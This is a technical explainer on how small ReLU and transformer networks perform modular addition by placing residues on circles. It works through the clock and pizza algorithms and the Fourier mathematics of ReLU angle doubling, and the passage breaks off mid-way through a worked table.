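# How ReLU networks add angles: circular features in modular addition

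## Modular addition, residues on a circle, and what a ReLU can compute

Modular addition is addition in which totals wrap around at a fixed number p, called the modulus. With p = 12, it works like hours on a clock. For example, 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers 0 to p − 1 are called residues. There are only p² pairs of residues to add, or 12,769 for p = 113, and a small neural network can learn to add them all after training on a fraction of them.

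Modular addition has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which algorithm the network runs. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) compare networks trained on this task to fruit flies, because they are small enough to map connection by connection and easy to train by the thousand. Many of these networks place the residues on circles and add angles. This is odd because their hidden units, the processing elements between input and output, are ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, x), and the graph of this function is a straight line with one bend, which has no obvious connection to rotation.

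### Inputs, outputs and two architectures

A network for modular addition receives each residue as a one-hot vector, which has p entries, all zero except for a 1 in that residue's position. This encoding doesn't indicate that the residues are numbers, since 3 and 4 are exactly as far apart as 3 and 90. The first layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, which picks out one column. That column is the residue's embedding, a list of (say) 128 numbers learned in training. Any geometry among the embeddings must therefore come from training on the sums. The network outputs p logits, one for each candidate answer c, and its answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

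Two architectures that differ in one part recur in the literature. The first is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues used one with p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its input is the sequence "a b =". Four attention heads carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=", a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with 512 ReLU units processes the result, and a final linear map produces the logits. The attention weights, which determine how much of a and how much of b each head passes on, vary with a and b in this design.

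The second architecture is the same kind of network with the attention weights held constant. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared the two at p = 59 and pointed out that the constant-attention version is in effect a plain ReLU MLP. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings together, after a fixed linear map. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, drop a path around the MLP whose contribution is small, and the whole network then reduces to one line:

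logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σᵢ Vᵢ(c) · ReLU(uᵢ(a) + uᵢ(b))

Here uᵢ(a) is the weight from residue a to hidden unit i, and Vᵢ(c) is the weight from that unit to the answer c. The unit's pre-activation is the sum uᵢ(a) + uᵢ(b). The network combines the two inputs only in that sum, and the ReLU is the only nonlinear step.

### Circles of different frequency

To put the residues on a circle, give residue a the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. Its coordinates are (cos w_k a, sin w_k a). With k = 1 the residues follow one another in the usual order, as on a clock. With k = 2 each residue lies two places on from the one before it, so the sequence laps the circle twice and the second lap fills the gaps that the first one left. For p = 7 the orders are:

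| Frequency k | Residues in order round the circle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 |
| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5 |

The seven points are the same in every row and only the labels move. Each row serves equally well for addition, since going from a to a + b always means a turn through w_k·b, and p steps of w_k make exactly k full turns, which takes care of the wrapping. (If p is not prime, some frequencies fail: with p = 12 and k = 2, residues 0 and 6 land on the same point. Experimenters mostly choose primes.)

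Row 4 is row 3 read backwards. In general, w_(p−k)·a = 2πa − w_k·a, so replacing k by p − k keeps every cosine the same and flips the sign of every sine, which reflects the circle. If we count each circle and its reflection once, the frequencies run from 1 to (p − 1)/2, giving 56 for p = 113.

### Fourier components and principal components

Fourier components are the natural way to look for such circles in a table of weights. Take any function f on the residues, for instance the list of weights uᵢ(0), uᵢ(1), …, uᵢ(p − 1) by which the residues enter one hidden unit. For odd p, it equals a constant plus a sum of waves:

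f(a) = A₀ + Σ_k [A_k cos(w_k a) + B_k sin(w_k a)], with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

The bracket for a given k is the Fourier component of f at that frequency. The rewriting replaces p values with p coefficients, so it neither loses nor adds information. The bracket can also be written as r·cos(w_k a − φ), a single wave of amplitude r that peaks at the angle φ, its phase. An arbitrary list of weights generally has components at every frequency, but the weights a unit uses to read from one circle have a component at only one. Researchers look for this sparsity.

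Principal components help us visualize points in 128 dimensions. The first principal component of the p embeddings is the direction along which they spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the embeddings against the first two components gives the two-dimensional view that preserves the most spread. Since a circle spreads equally in two directions, a large one tends to show up as a pair of successive components, without any assumption about its frequency.

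### How the circles came to light

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this sort and reported that a network can begin to answer unseen sums correctly long after it has memorised the training sums. The title refers to this delay. They also projected one network's output weights for addition modulo 97 onto a plane and traced a closed "number line" through the residues by repeatedly adding 8. If neighbours on that loop differ by exactly 8, it is a circle of frequency 12, since 12 × 8 = 96, one less than the modulus.

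In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) plotted the first two principal components of a transformer's input embeddings at several stages of training and saw structure emerge. In a toy network with two-dimensional embeddings, the residues formed a circle. Neither paper analyzed the layers that compute an answer from two points on a circle.

Nanda and colleagues did much of that work. They trained the transformer described above on 30% of the pairs and took the Fourier transform of its embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size, and the later layers made significant use of five, the network's key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In their account, the network combines the two points at angles w_k·a and w_k·b to get the point at angle w_k(a + b), then scores each candidate c by cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c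 is the right answer. A weighted sum of five such cosines, one per key frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all 113³ combinations of a, b and c.

One circle is enough to give the right answer the top score, but five circles give it a larger margin. On the circle of frequency 14, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, because 14 × 8 = 112, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. With equal weights, the five cosines sum to 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the answer that is off by 8.

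The ablations, experiments that delete part of a network's signal and measure the effect, are the best evidence that the network depends on these frequencies. The intact network's loss, the error measure that training reduces, was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss markedly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. If the account is correct, ten directions should matter in the MLP's output, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal odds.

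Four more networks, trained from other random starts, each learned three or four key frequencies, a different set each time. Deleting those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. These results are strong evidence that the networks compute with the circles and that the rest is left over from training.

Later work using other tools has mostly confirmed this picture. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) measures loops in the embeddings without Fourier analysis, and at p = 197 its index of the strongest loop rises from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25 over training. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) finds, in simulated training, signs of several circles of equal size in planes at right angles to each other. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units at p = 23 and found that the weights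 into each unit trace a single cosine almost perfectly. Together, the units covered all 11 available frequencies, so networks do not always settle on a few frequencies like Nanda's five. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) mainly addresses a separate question, why training on labels alone produces evenly spaced circles.

Not all networks learn circles, however. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers over a range of widths and attention settings, and only 34% passed their test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the residues along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The test is strict because it requires each of the first four principal components to be close to a pure wave. Circles of exactly equal size could fail it, since principal components may then mix one circle with another. Still, some networks solve the task without circles, so conclusions that depend on circles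 are limited to the networks that have them.

### What a ReLU layer can and cannot do with two angles

Going from the angles of a and b to the angle of a + b looks like simple addition, but the network does not hold angles. It holds coordinates. Write α for the angle w_k·a and β for the angle w_k·b; the rule for coordinates is then

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β,

with a similar formula for the sine. Every term multiplies a quantity that depends on a by a quantity that depends on b. A ReLU layer has no multiplication of inputs in it. Each unit forms a weighted sum and sets it to zero if it is negative, so the layer's output is piecewise linear: flat facets that meet along creases. The product of two variables is a saddle, curved at every point. Enough facets can approximate a saddle, as they can approximate most surfaces, but that general fact does not tell anyone which facets a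 trained network uses or why a few hundred suffice.

A small identity narrows the search:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

A ReLU outputs half its input plus half the input's absolute value, or ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For x = 3, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.5, which add to 3; for x = −3, they are −1.5 and 1.5, which add to 0.

The linear half of the ReLU does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. In the constant-attention network, it contributes a function of a plus a function of b to each logit, say F_c(a) + G_c(b). We can sum this contribution for the right answer, c = a + b, over all p² pairs. For any fixed a, c takes each residue value once as b runs through the residues, so the F terms sum to the total of F_c(a) over all a and c. The G terms likewise sum to the total of G_c(b) over all b and c. By the same argument, the sum for the wrong answer c = a + b + 1 is identical. A purely linear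 network therefore cannot score the right answer above this wrong one on every pair. In a ReLU network, the linear halves give the right answer no advantage on average, so adding the angles has to involve the absolute values.

Learned attention is another way to form products, because a head multiplies the embeddings it passes on by weights that depend on a and b. The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates this way, whereas the pizza algorithm uses absolute values. But attention accounts for only part of what Nanda and colleagues observed. In their main network, two of the four heads form products, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and nearly the same output, so their products cancel and the pair only amplifies the embeddings it passes on. Attention therefore supplies no product at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, yet the MLP's output contains cos(w_k(a +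 b)) for all five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found that for 433 of the MLP's 512 units, a polynomial with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency captures more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activation. Replacing those units with their polynomials raises the loss by only 3%. The polynomials summarize the units' outputs well, but they don't explain why a ReLU applied to a weighted sum should behave like a product. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. Yip and colleagues argue that the earlier work identifies the features that enter and leave the MLP but treats the step between them as a black box. They are right, and the constant-attention network makes the gap plain, because attention there forms no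 products at any frequency and the hidden units have only the sum of two points on a circle to work with.

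## Combining the two inputs: multiply coordinates or average points

Zhong and colleagues describe two methods, which they call the clock and the pizza, for getting from the points for a and b to the point for their sum. Both start with the two residues on a circle of frequency k and finish by comparing a computed point with the position of each candidate answer on a circle of the same frequency. In between, the clock multiplies the points' coordinates, while the pizza averages the two points.

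The arithmetic is easiest to follow with p = 12 and k = 1, where each step round the circle is 30 degrees. Residue 0 is at the point (1, 0), and angles are measured anticlockwise from there, so residue 6 is at 180 degrees and residue 8 is at 240 degrees.

### The clock: multiplying coordinates

Write (x_a, y_a) and (x_b, y_b) for the two points. The clock computes a new point from four products:

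x = x_a·x_b − y_a·y_b

y = x_a·y_b + y_a·x_b

These are the addition formulas for cosine and sine, so the new point is (cos w_k(a + b), sin w_k(a + b)). This is also the rule for multiplying two complex numbers, which adds their angles.

Take 8 + 6. Residue 8 has coordinates (−0.5, −0.866) and residue 6 has (−1, 0). The rule gives x = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and y = 0 + 0.866 = 0.866, which is the point at 60 degrees, where residue 2 sits. (The full angle, 240 + 180 = 420 degrees, is the same direction as 60.)

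The last step scores each candidate c by taking the dot product of the new point and (cos w_k c, sin w_k c), which means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. Both points lie on a circle of radius 1, so the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, and the logit is cos(w_k(a + b − c)). In the example, answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866 each, and answer 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The candidates' positions are constants stored in the weights, so an ordinary linear layer can do this scoring, and only the middle step has to multiply two variable quantities.

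The clock's output depends only on the sum of a and b, so every pair of residues that sums to 2 maps to the same point and produces the same twelve scores.

### How attention supplies a product

Nanda and colleagues discovered this algorithm in their transformer and called it Fourier multiplication. Part of the multiplying takes place in the attention heads. At the position of "=", a head outputs a weighted sum

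A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b),

where v(a), the value, is a linear function of the embedding of a, and A is the attention weight on a. (The head also puts some weight on "=" itself, but this averages less than half a percent.) If A is constant, the output is linear in the two embeddings. If A varies with the residues, the head multiplies one quantity that depends on them by another.

In the trained network, A has a simple form. Each head assigns every residue a score, and the scores trace out something close to a single wave. The head subtracts the score of b from the score of a and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The differences run from roughly −5 to 5, far enough to reach the flat ends of the S, yet a straight line captures 97.5% of the variance. Swapping the sigmoid for the best straight line even lowered the loss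 a little, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. To a good approximation, then,

A = 0.5 + s(a) − s(b),

where s is a wave of one frequency. This form explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the weights of all four heads. Substituting it into the head's output gives

½[v(a) + v(b)] + [s(a)v(a) + s(b)v(b)] − [s(a)v(b) + s(b)v(a)].

The last bracket does the work. In it, the part of the attention weight that depends on one residue multiplies the value of the other. Suppose that s(a) = α·cos(w_k a) and that one entry of v(a) is sin(w_k a). The bracket becomes

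α[cos(w_k a)·sin(w_k b) + cos(w_k b)·sin(w_k a)] = α·sin(w_k(a + b)),

which is one of the two coordinates that the clock needs. The minus sign in front is harmless, since later weights can reverse it. The other terms each depend on one residue at a time.

The remaining coordinate is harder to get. If another entry of v(a) is cos(w_k a), the same bracket gives 2α·cos(w_k a)·cos(w_k b), which equals α[cos(w_k(a + b)) + cos(w_k(a − b))]. Removing the unwanted second cosine requires the product sin(w_k a)·sin(w_k b), which a head with this s cannot form. Nanda and colleagues found only one product-forming head at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. Under the straight-line approximation, attention therefore does not complete the clock computation even at those two frequencies, and the MLP has to finish it.

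*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows the products more directly. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer, a network that generates images by removing noise, to take pictures of two letters that stood for residues modulo 23 and draw the letter for their sum. The attention weights and the values were both concentrated on the same four frequencies, as waves that each depended on only one residue. In the next layer, measured before its nonlinearity, these single waves had largely disappeared and products such as cos(w_k a)·sin(w_k b) dominated. Only a linear map separates that point from the output of attention, so the products probably come from attention. When Kim and colleagues projected the layer onto directions associated with the correct image, the products also appeared with the signs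 and pairings that the addition formulas require.

Products in attention do not by themselves make a complete clock, and Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in trained networks. Without learned attention, when A is held constant at 0.5, s is zero and the head outputs ½[v(a) + v(b)], the average of the two values.

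### The pizza: averaging two points

The pizza starts from this average. (Some papers use the sum of the points, which is twice as long and otherwise the same.) To see where the average lies, describe the two angles by their midpoint m and half their difference d:

m = w_k(a + b)/2 and d = w_k(a − b)/2,

so that w_k a = m + d and w_k b = m − d. The addition formulas then give

cos(m + d) + cos(m − d) = 2·cos d·cos m

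sin(m + d) + sin(m − d) = 2·cos d·sin m.

Halving both lines gives the average:

average = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)).

The result is a number that depends only on the difference a − b, times a point on the circle that depends only on the sum a + b. The two residues lie symmetrically on either side of the direction m, so the midpoint of the straight line between them lies along m, or directly opposite if the cosine is negative. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, the distance factor, which shrinks as the residues get farther apart on the circle.

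Averaging the two points gives a point whose direction encodes the sum, without any multiplication. But the angle of that direction is only half the required angle, and halving an angle loses information.

### Why the half-angle is ambiguous

Angles repeat after a full turn, so 60 degrees and 420 degrees are the same direction. But half of 60 is 30, and half of 420 is 210, which points the opposite way. The average therefore points either along the half-angle or directly opposite it.

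All pairs (a, b) with the same answer c have their averages on one line through the centre, at angle w_k c/2, but the averages can fall on either side of the centre. The sum a + b is c, or c + p if it wraps. Since w_k·p = 2πk, wrapping adds πk to the midpoint angle, or k half turns. A negative cosine adds one more half turn, and half turns about the centre keep the average on the same line.

For answer 2 with p = 12, that line is at 30 degrees, and these are all the pairs that land on it, ignoring order:

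| Pair | Steps apart on the circle | Average | Length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0.866, 0.5) | 1 | 30° |
| 0, 2 | 2 | (0.75, 0.433) | 0.866 | 30° |
| 11, 3 | 4 | (0.433, 0.25) | 0.5 | 30° |
| 10, 4 | 6 | (0, 0) | 0 | none |
| 9, 5 | 4 | (−0.433, −0.25) | 0.5 | 210° |
| 8, 6 | 2 | (−0.75, −0.433) | 0.866 | 210° |
| 7, 7 | 0 | (−0.866, −0.5) | 1 | 210° |

The midpoints of the pairs are spread along the line across the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is at the centre, so it has no direction and the pizza algorithm fails for that pair.

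A linear layer cannot score these averages correctly, because it gives opposite points scores of equal size and opposite sign. If it gives answer 2 a positive score for the pair 1, 1, it gives answer 2 an equally negative score for the pair 7, 7, which has the same answer. Adding a constant to the score doesn't help, because the constant is the same for every pair. The network needs a step that treats opposite points alike.

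Doubling the angle removes an unwanted half turn, because the half turn becomes a full turn, which changes nothing. For example, twice 30 degrees is 60 degrees, and twice 210 degrees is 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees. The doubled angle is w_k(a + b), the angle of the answer.

### Where the slices come from

Each of the p possible answers has its own line through the centre. With p = 12 and k = 1, the line for answer c is at 15c degrees, from 0 degrees for answer 0 to 165 degrees for answer 11. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite wedges, each 15 degrees wide, and both belong to that line's answer. The wedges cut the disc into 24 slices, or 2p in general, which give the pizza algorithm its name. The averages can fall anywhere on the disc, whereas the clock algorithm uses only points on its rim.

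An error of a given size in the embeddings or weights is more likely to change the answer when the average is shorter. The average lies on the centre line of its slice, 7.5 degrees from either edge. At length 1 it would have to move 0.13 to cross into a neighbouring slice, but only half as far at length 0.5.

### From the average to the logits

After averaging, the pizza as Zhong and colleagues define it has two steps left. It replaces the average with a point of the same length at twice the angle,

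(D·cos w_k(a + b), D·sin w_k(a + b)), where D is the distance factor,

and then scores each candidate c by the same dot product as the clock. ReLUs can carry out the doubling approximately, because they supply absolute values, and an absolute value is the same for a number and its negative.

For 8 + 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.433), with length 0.866 and direction 210 degrees. Doubling the angle while keeping the length gives (0.433, 0.75), at 60 degrees. Answer 2 scores highest, as it did for the clock. Its score is 0.866, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.75 and answer 8 scores −0.866.

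The network could also skip the doubling and score each answer by the absolute value of the dot product between the average and the direction of that answer's line, (cos(w_k c/2), sin(w_k c/2)). The right answer would still have the highest score. Zhong and colleagues mention this variant but say it is not common in trained networks. As written, it needs a separate absolute value for every candidate, whereas a linear layer can score all the candidates from the doubled point's two coordinates. It also separates the answers poorly. For the pair 1, 1, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.966 against 1 for the right one, a gap of 0.034, compared with 0.134 for the doubled angle.

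### What the two formulas predict about confidence

For one circle, the logits are:

Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The formulas differ only by the distance factor, which is the same for every candidate c. The factor therefore doesn't change the order of the candidates, and a noiseless pizza network gets every pair right unless the factor is exactly zero. But it shrinks the gaps between the candidates' logits. The network converts logits to probabilities using exponentials, so a gap of g between two answers means odds of e^g to 1.

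The cosines above are too small to give much confidence by themselves, and trained networks scale them up. The multipliers in Nanda and colleagues' main network run from about 42 to 67. With a multiplier of 50, a single circle gives the following odds for answer 2 over answer 3 at p = 12:

| Pair | Distance factor | Clock: odds of 2 over 3 | Pizza: odds of 2 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 810 to 1 | 810 to 1 |
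| 8, 6 | 0.866 | 810 to 1 | 330 to 1 |
| 11, 3 | 0.5 | 810 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 10, 4 | 0 | 810 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A clock network gives the right answer the same logit for every pair of residues. In a pizza network, that logit is highest when the two residues are equal and falls as they move apart on the circle. Researchers test trained networks for this pattern.

The distance factor is hard to avoid in a network with constant attention. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike equals cos(w_k(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b. Taking the absolute value preserves this factorization, since |uv| = |u|·|v|. So if the hidden units read both residues from one circle in the same way and add no constant before the ReLU, the absolute-value half of every unit contains the distance factor, and no choice of output weights can remove it. Zhong and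 colleagues therefore identify the pizza algorithm by the distance factor in its logits and allow the circuit that produces them to vary.

The clock and pizza formulas are easy to confuse because they are strongly correlated. Over all combinations of a, b and c, the best multiple of the clock formula explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in the pizza formula. A fairly good fit to cos(w_k(a + b − c)) therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the clock. But the sum of cosines that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their main network explains 95% of the variance in its logits. It could not explain that much if every circle in the network were a pure pizza.

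## Doubling an angle with ReLUs

The pizza algorithm has to double the angle of the average, and its only nonlinearity is a layer of ReLUs. For 8 + 6 at p = 12, it has to turn the average (−0.75, −0.433), at 210 degrees, into a point at 60 degrees. Eight ReLUs can double the angle approximately, and five well-placed ones do it better.

### Two absolute values

The simplest recipe is in an appendix by Zhong and colleagues. For any angle t,

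|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Both sides repeat every half turn, and they agree exactly at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, where they equal 1, 0 and −1. They differ most near 20 and 70 degrees, by about 0.17. At 20 degrees, the left side is 0.940 − 0.342 = 0.598, while cos 40° is 0.766.

Most of that gap is a difference of scale, as the Fourier series of the absolute value shows:

|cos t| = 2/π + (4/π)·[cos 2t/3 − cos 4t/15 + cos 6t/35 − …]

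The graph of |sin t| is the same graph moved along by 90 degrees. The move flips the sign of the cos 2t and cos 6t terms and leaves the constant and the cos 4t term unchanged. Subtracting one series from the other doubles the terms that flip and cancels the rest:

|cos t| − |sin t| = (8/3π) cos 2t + (8/35π) cos 6t + (8/99π) cos 10t + …

The coefficients are about 0.849, 0.073 and 0.026. Larger output weights can make up for the first being below 1, since this shrinks every logit in the same proportion. The other terms are harmful, mainly the cos 6t term, which is 3/35 (8.6%) as large as the cos 2t term.

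Now let (x, y) be the average of the two points. With m = w_k(a + b)/2 and d = w_k(a − b)/2 as before, x = cos d·cos m and y = cos d·sin m, so

|x| − |y| = |cos d|·(|cos m| − |sin m|) ≈ |cos d|·cos 2m.

Here |cos d| is the distance factor and 2m is w_k(a + b), so this is the first coordinate of the point the pizza algorithm needs. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the formula takes four.

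The second coordinate needs sin 2m. Since sin 2m = cos 2(m − 45°), the same formula works with the axes turned by 45 degrees:

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos d|·sin 2m.

That takes four more ReLUs, eight in all.

For 8 + 6, the first formula gives 0.75 − 0.433 = 0.317, and the second gives (1.183 − 0.317)/√2 = 0.612. The point (0.317, 0.612) is at 62.6 degrees instead of 60. Its dot products with the candidates' positions give scores of 0.689 for answer 2, 0.612 for answer 3 and 0.581 for answer 1. Answer 2 still scores highest, but the error has moved the point towards 3.

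The error in the direction depends only on m and never exceeds about 3.2 degrees. At p = 12, the answers are 30 degrees apart, so the circuit picks the right one as long as the error is less than 15 degrees. At p = 59, the modulus that Zhong and colleagues used, the limit is 3.05 degrees, and the error sometimes exceeds it. For example, on a circle of frequency 1, the circuit computes 5 + 6 as a point at 70.3 degrees. Answer 11 is at 67.1 degrees and answer 12 is at 73.2, so the point is slightly closer to 12 and the circuit gets the sum wrong. A network at this modulus needs either a more accurate circuit or a second circle to distinguish such close answers.

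### Units with any phase

Trained networks tend to use more units than this, at less regular angles. Zhong and colleagues print the weights of one network in which 44 hidden units read from a single circle. A general account has to allow for any number of units and any phases.

A unit with input phase φ has weight cos(w_k a − φ) from residue a and weight cos(w_k b − φ) from b. These sum to 2·cos d·cos(m − φ). The factor of 2, which only rescales the logits, appears because the unit adds the two points instead of averaging them. The unit is on, meaning its output is above zero, when the average lies within 90 degrees of the direction φ.

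Suppose that the weight from this unit to answer c is cos(w_k c − 2φ). When the unit is on, it raises the logits of answers near the angle 2φ and lowers those on the opposite side of the circle. This is phase doubling: the output phase is twice the input phase. The eight-ReLU circuit already follows this rule:

| ReLU applied to | Input phase | Output phase | Weight to answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
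| x | 0° | 0° | cos w_k c |
| (x + y)/√2 | 45° | 90° | sin w_k c |
| y | 90° | 180° | −cos w_k c |
| (y − x)/√2 | 135° | 270° | −sin w_k c |
| −x | 180° | 0° | cos w_k c |
| −(x + y)/√2 | 225° | 90° | sin w_k c |
| −y | 270° | 180° | −cos w_k c |
| (x − y)/√2 | 315° | 270° | −sin w_k c |

The minus signs in the two formulas, which look like a trick, are what phase doubling produces at these eight angles.

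A single unit gives little information about the sum, because it is on for half of all directions and raises the scores of the same answers whenever it is on. The network gets the right answer only by adding up the outputs of many units with different phases, which He and colleagues describe as majority voting.

### The integral

The sum is easiest to work out with a unit at every phase, so that it becomes an integral over φ. Yip and colleagues found the identity that applies. Over a full turn of φ,

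∫ ReLU(cos(m − φ))·cos(w_k c − 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(2m − w_k c).

(They write the phases with plus signs, which leaves the value unchanged.) The doubling is now exact. Since 2m = w_k(a + b), the right side is (2/3)·cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

Yip and colleagues prove the identity by integrating over the half turn on which the ReLU is on. Another route starts from the Fourier series of the ReLU of a cosine and shows more clearly why the phase must double:

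ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + (1/2) cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − (2/15π) cos 4x + (2/35π) cos 6x − …

Each term is a harmonic, a wave that completes n cycles per turn. Put x = m − φ and multiply the nth harmonic by the output weight. The rule cos A·cos B = ½cos(A + B) + ½cos(A − B) turns the product into

½cos(nm + w_k c − (n + 2)φ) + ½cos(nm − w_k c − (n − 2)φ).

As φ goes once round the circle, any wave that completes a whole number of cycles integrates to zero, because its positive and negative parts cancel. The only exception is the second wave when n = 2, which doesn't depend on φ and equals ½cos(2m − w_k c) throughout. Its integral over the full turn of 2π is π·cos(2m − w_k c). Multiplying this by the second harmonic's coefficient, 2/(3π), gives (2/3)·cos(2m − w_k c).

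Applying a ReLU to a cosine produces a mixture of harmonics. When each unit has an output phase of 2φ, the sum over units keeps only the harmonic at twice the input's frequency.

There is one loose end, because cos d can be negative, in which case the average points the opposite way and every pre-activation changes sign. But −cos(m − φ) is the pre-activation of a unit half a turn away, at phase φ + 180°. That unit's output phase is 2φ + 360°, which is the same as 2φ. Reversing the average therefore only makes each unit swap roles with the one opposite, and the integral keeps its value. In both cases the logit is

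|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × (2/3)·cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which is the pizza formula up to a constant.

### Which half of the ReLU does the work

In the series above, the linear half of the ReLU is the single term (1/2) cos x, and every other term comes from the absolute value. The linear term has n = 1, so it integrates to zero, and the whole 2/3 comes from the absolute value. (Yip and colleagues swap these two results in an appendix, but their next sentence is correct.) This is stronger than the averaging argument for ReLU networks in general, because with evenly spread phases the linear halves cancel for each pair of residues separately.

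He and colleagues tested which half of the ReLU matters by replacing the ReLU in their trained network for p = 23 without retraining the network. It still answered every pair correctly with |x|, but its accuracy fell to 4.1% with x, about the rate of guessing among 23 answers. The functions x², x⁴, x⁸ and eˣ also kept accuracy at 100%, whereas x³ gave 3.6%.

He and colleagues attribute the pattern to the even part of each function, the part that treats x and −x alike. The filter explains why this part matters. A replacement works if it gives a cosine a second harmonic of the right sign. Squaring does this, since cos² x = ½ + ½cos 2x, but cubing produces only the first and third harmonics, since cos³ x = ¾cos x + ¼cos 3x.

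Squaring doubles an angle better than a ReLU does because it produces no higher harmonics. Three squaring units with phases 120 degrees apart double an angle exactly, though the logits then contain the square of the distance factor.

The ReLU's series also has no odd harmonics above cos x, because |cos x| repeats every half turn and so contributes only even harmonics, while the linear half adds only cos x. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, proved that no choice of weights can produce these missing harmonics in a two-layer ReLU network without biases (the constants that a unit can add to its pre-activation) if its inputs lie on a circle or sphere. They fitted such a network, with 2,000 hidden units, to 51 points on the curve cos 3θ. It passed through every point using only even harmonics, but was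 badly wrong between the points. Adding biases removed the limitation.

A bias-free ReLU layer can therefore double an angle, or quadruple it less efficiently, but it cannot triple it. Doubling is enough to add two angles, because doubling the angle of the average of two points on the circle gives the sum of their angles.

### How many units are enough

A real layer has a finite number of units, N, so the integral becomes a sum. Yip and colleagues view this sum as numerical integration, in which each unit is a rectangle under the curve. If the phases are evenly spaced, the Fourier series gives the error exactly. The figures below for evenly spaced phases are calculated from that series, not measured on trained networks.

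Over N evenly spaced phases, a wave with q cycles per turn adds up to zero unless q is a multiple of N. The nth harmonic produces two waves, with n + 2 and n − 2 cycles, so it remains in the sum only if n + 2 or n − 2 is a multiple of N. The second harmonic always remains, since 2 − 2 = 0 is a multiple of any N. Any other harmonic that remains is an error, and for even n its size relative to the second harmonic is 3/(n² − 1).

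With three units, the linear term survives, because 1 + 2 = 3. It is 3π/4, or 2.4, times as large as the wanted term, and the circuit fails. Four units fail for a different reason. Their output phases are 0, 180, 0 and 180 degrees, so they produce the cosine coordinate but never the sine. They are the first half of the eight-ReLU circuit. From five units on, the method works:

| Units | Largest unwanted harmonic | Size relative to the wanted term | Largest error in direction |
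|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8th | 1/21 (4.8%) | 1.5° |
| 6 | 4th | 1/5 (20%) | 8.8° |
| 7 | 12th | 3/143 (2.1%) | 0.5° |
| 8 | 6th | 3/35 (8.6%) | 3.2° |
| 10 | 8th | 1/21 (4.8%) | 1.5° |

The row for eight units describes the circuit introduced at the start, and its value of 3/35 matches the one from the series for |cos t| − |sin t|.

Five units do better than eight because an even number of evenly spaced phases always forms opposite pairs. The two units in a pair have the same absolute-value half, since |−x| = |x|, and the same output phase, since a half turn doubles to a full turn. Eight units therefore provide only four distinct absolute-value halves, while five units provide five, since no two of their phases are opposite. The advantage of opposite pairs is that their linear halves cancel within each pair, whereas with five units the linear halves cancel only when the network adds all five.

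Here is the five-unit circuit on 8 + 6, starting from the average (−0.75, −0.433):

| Input phase | Pre-activation | After the ReLU | Output phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.750 | 0 | 0° |
| 72° | −0.644 | 0 | 144° |
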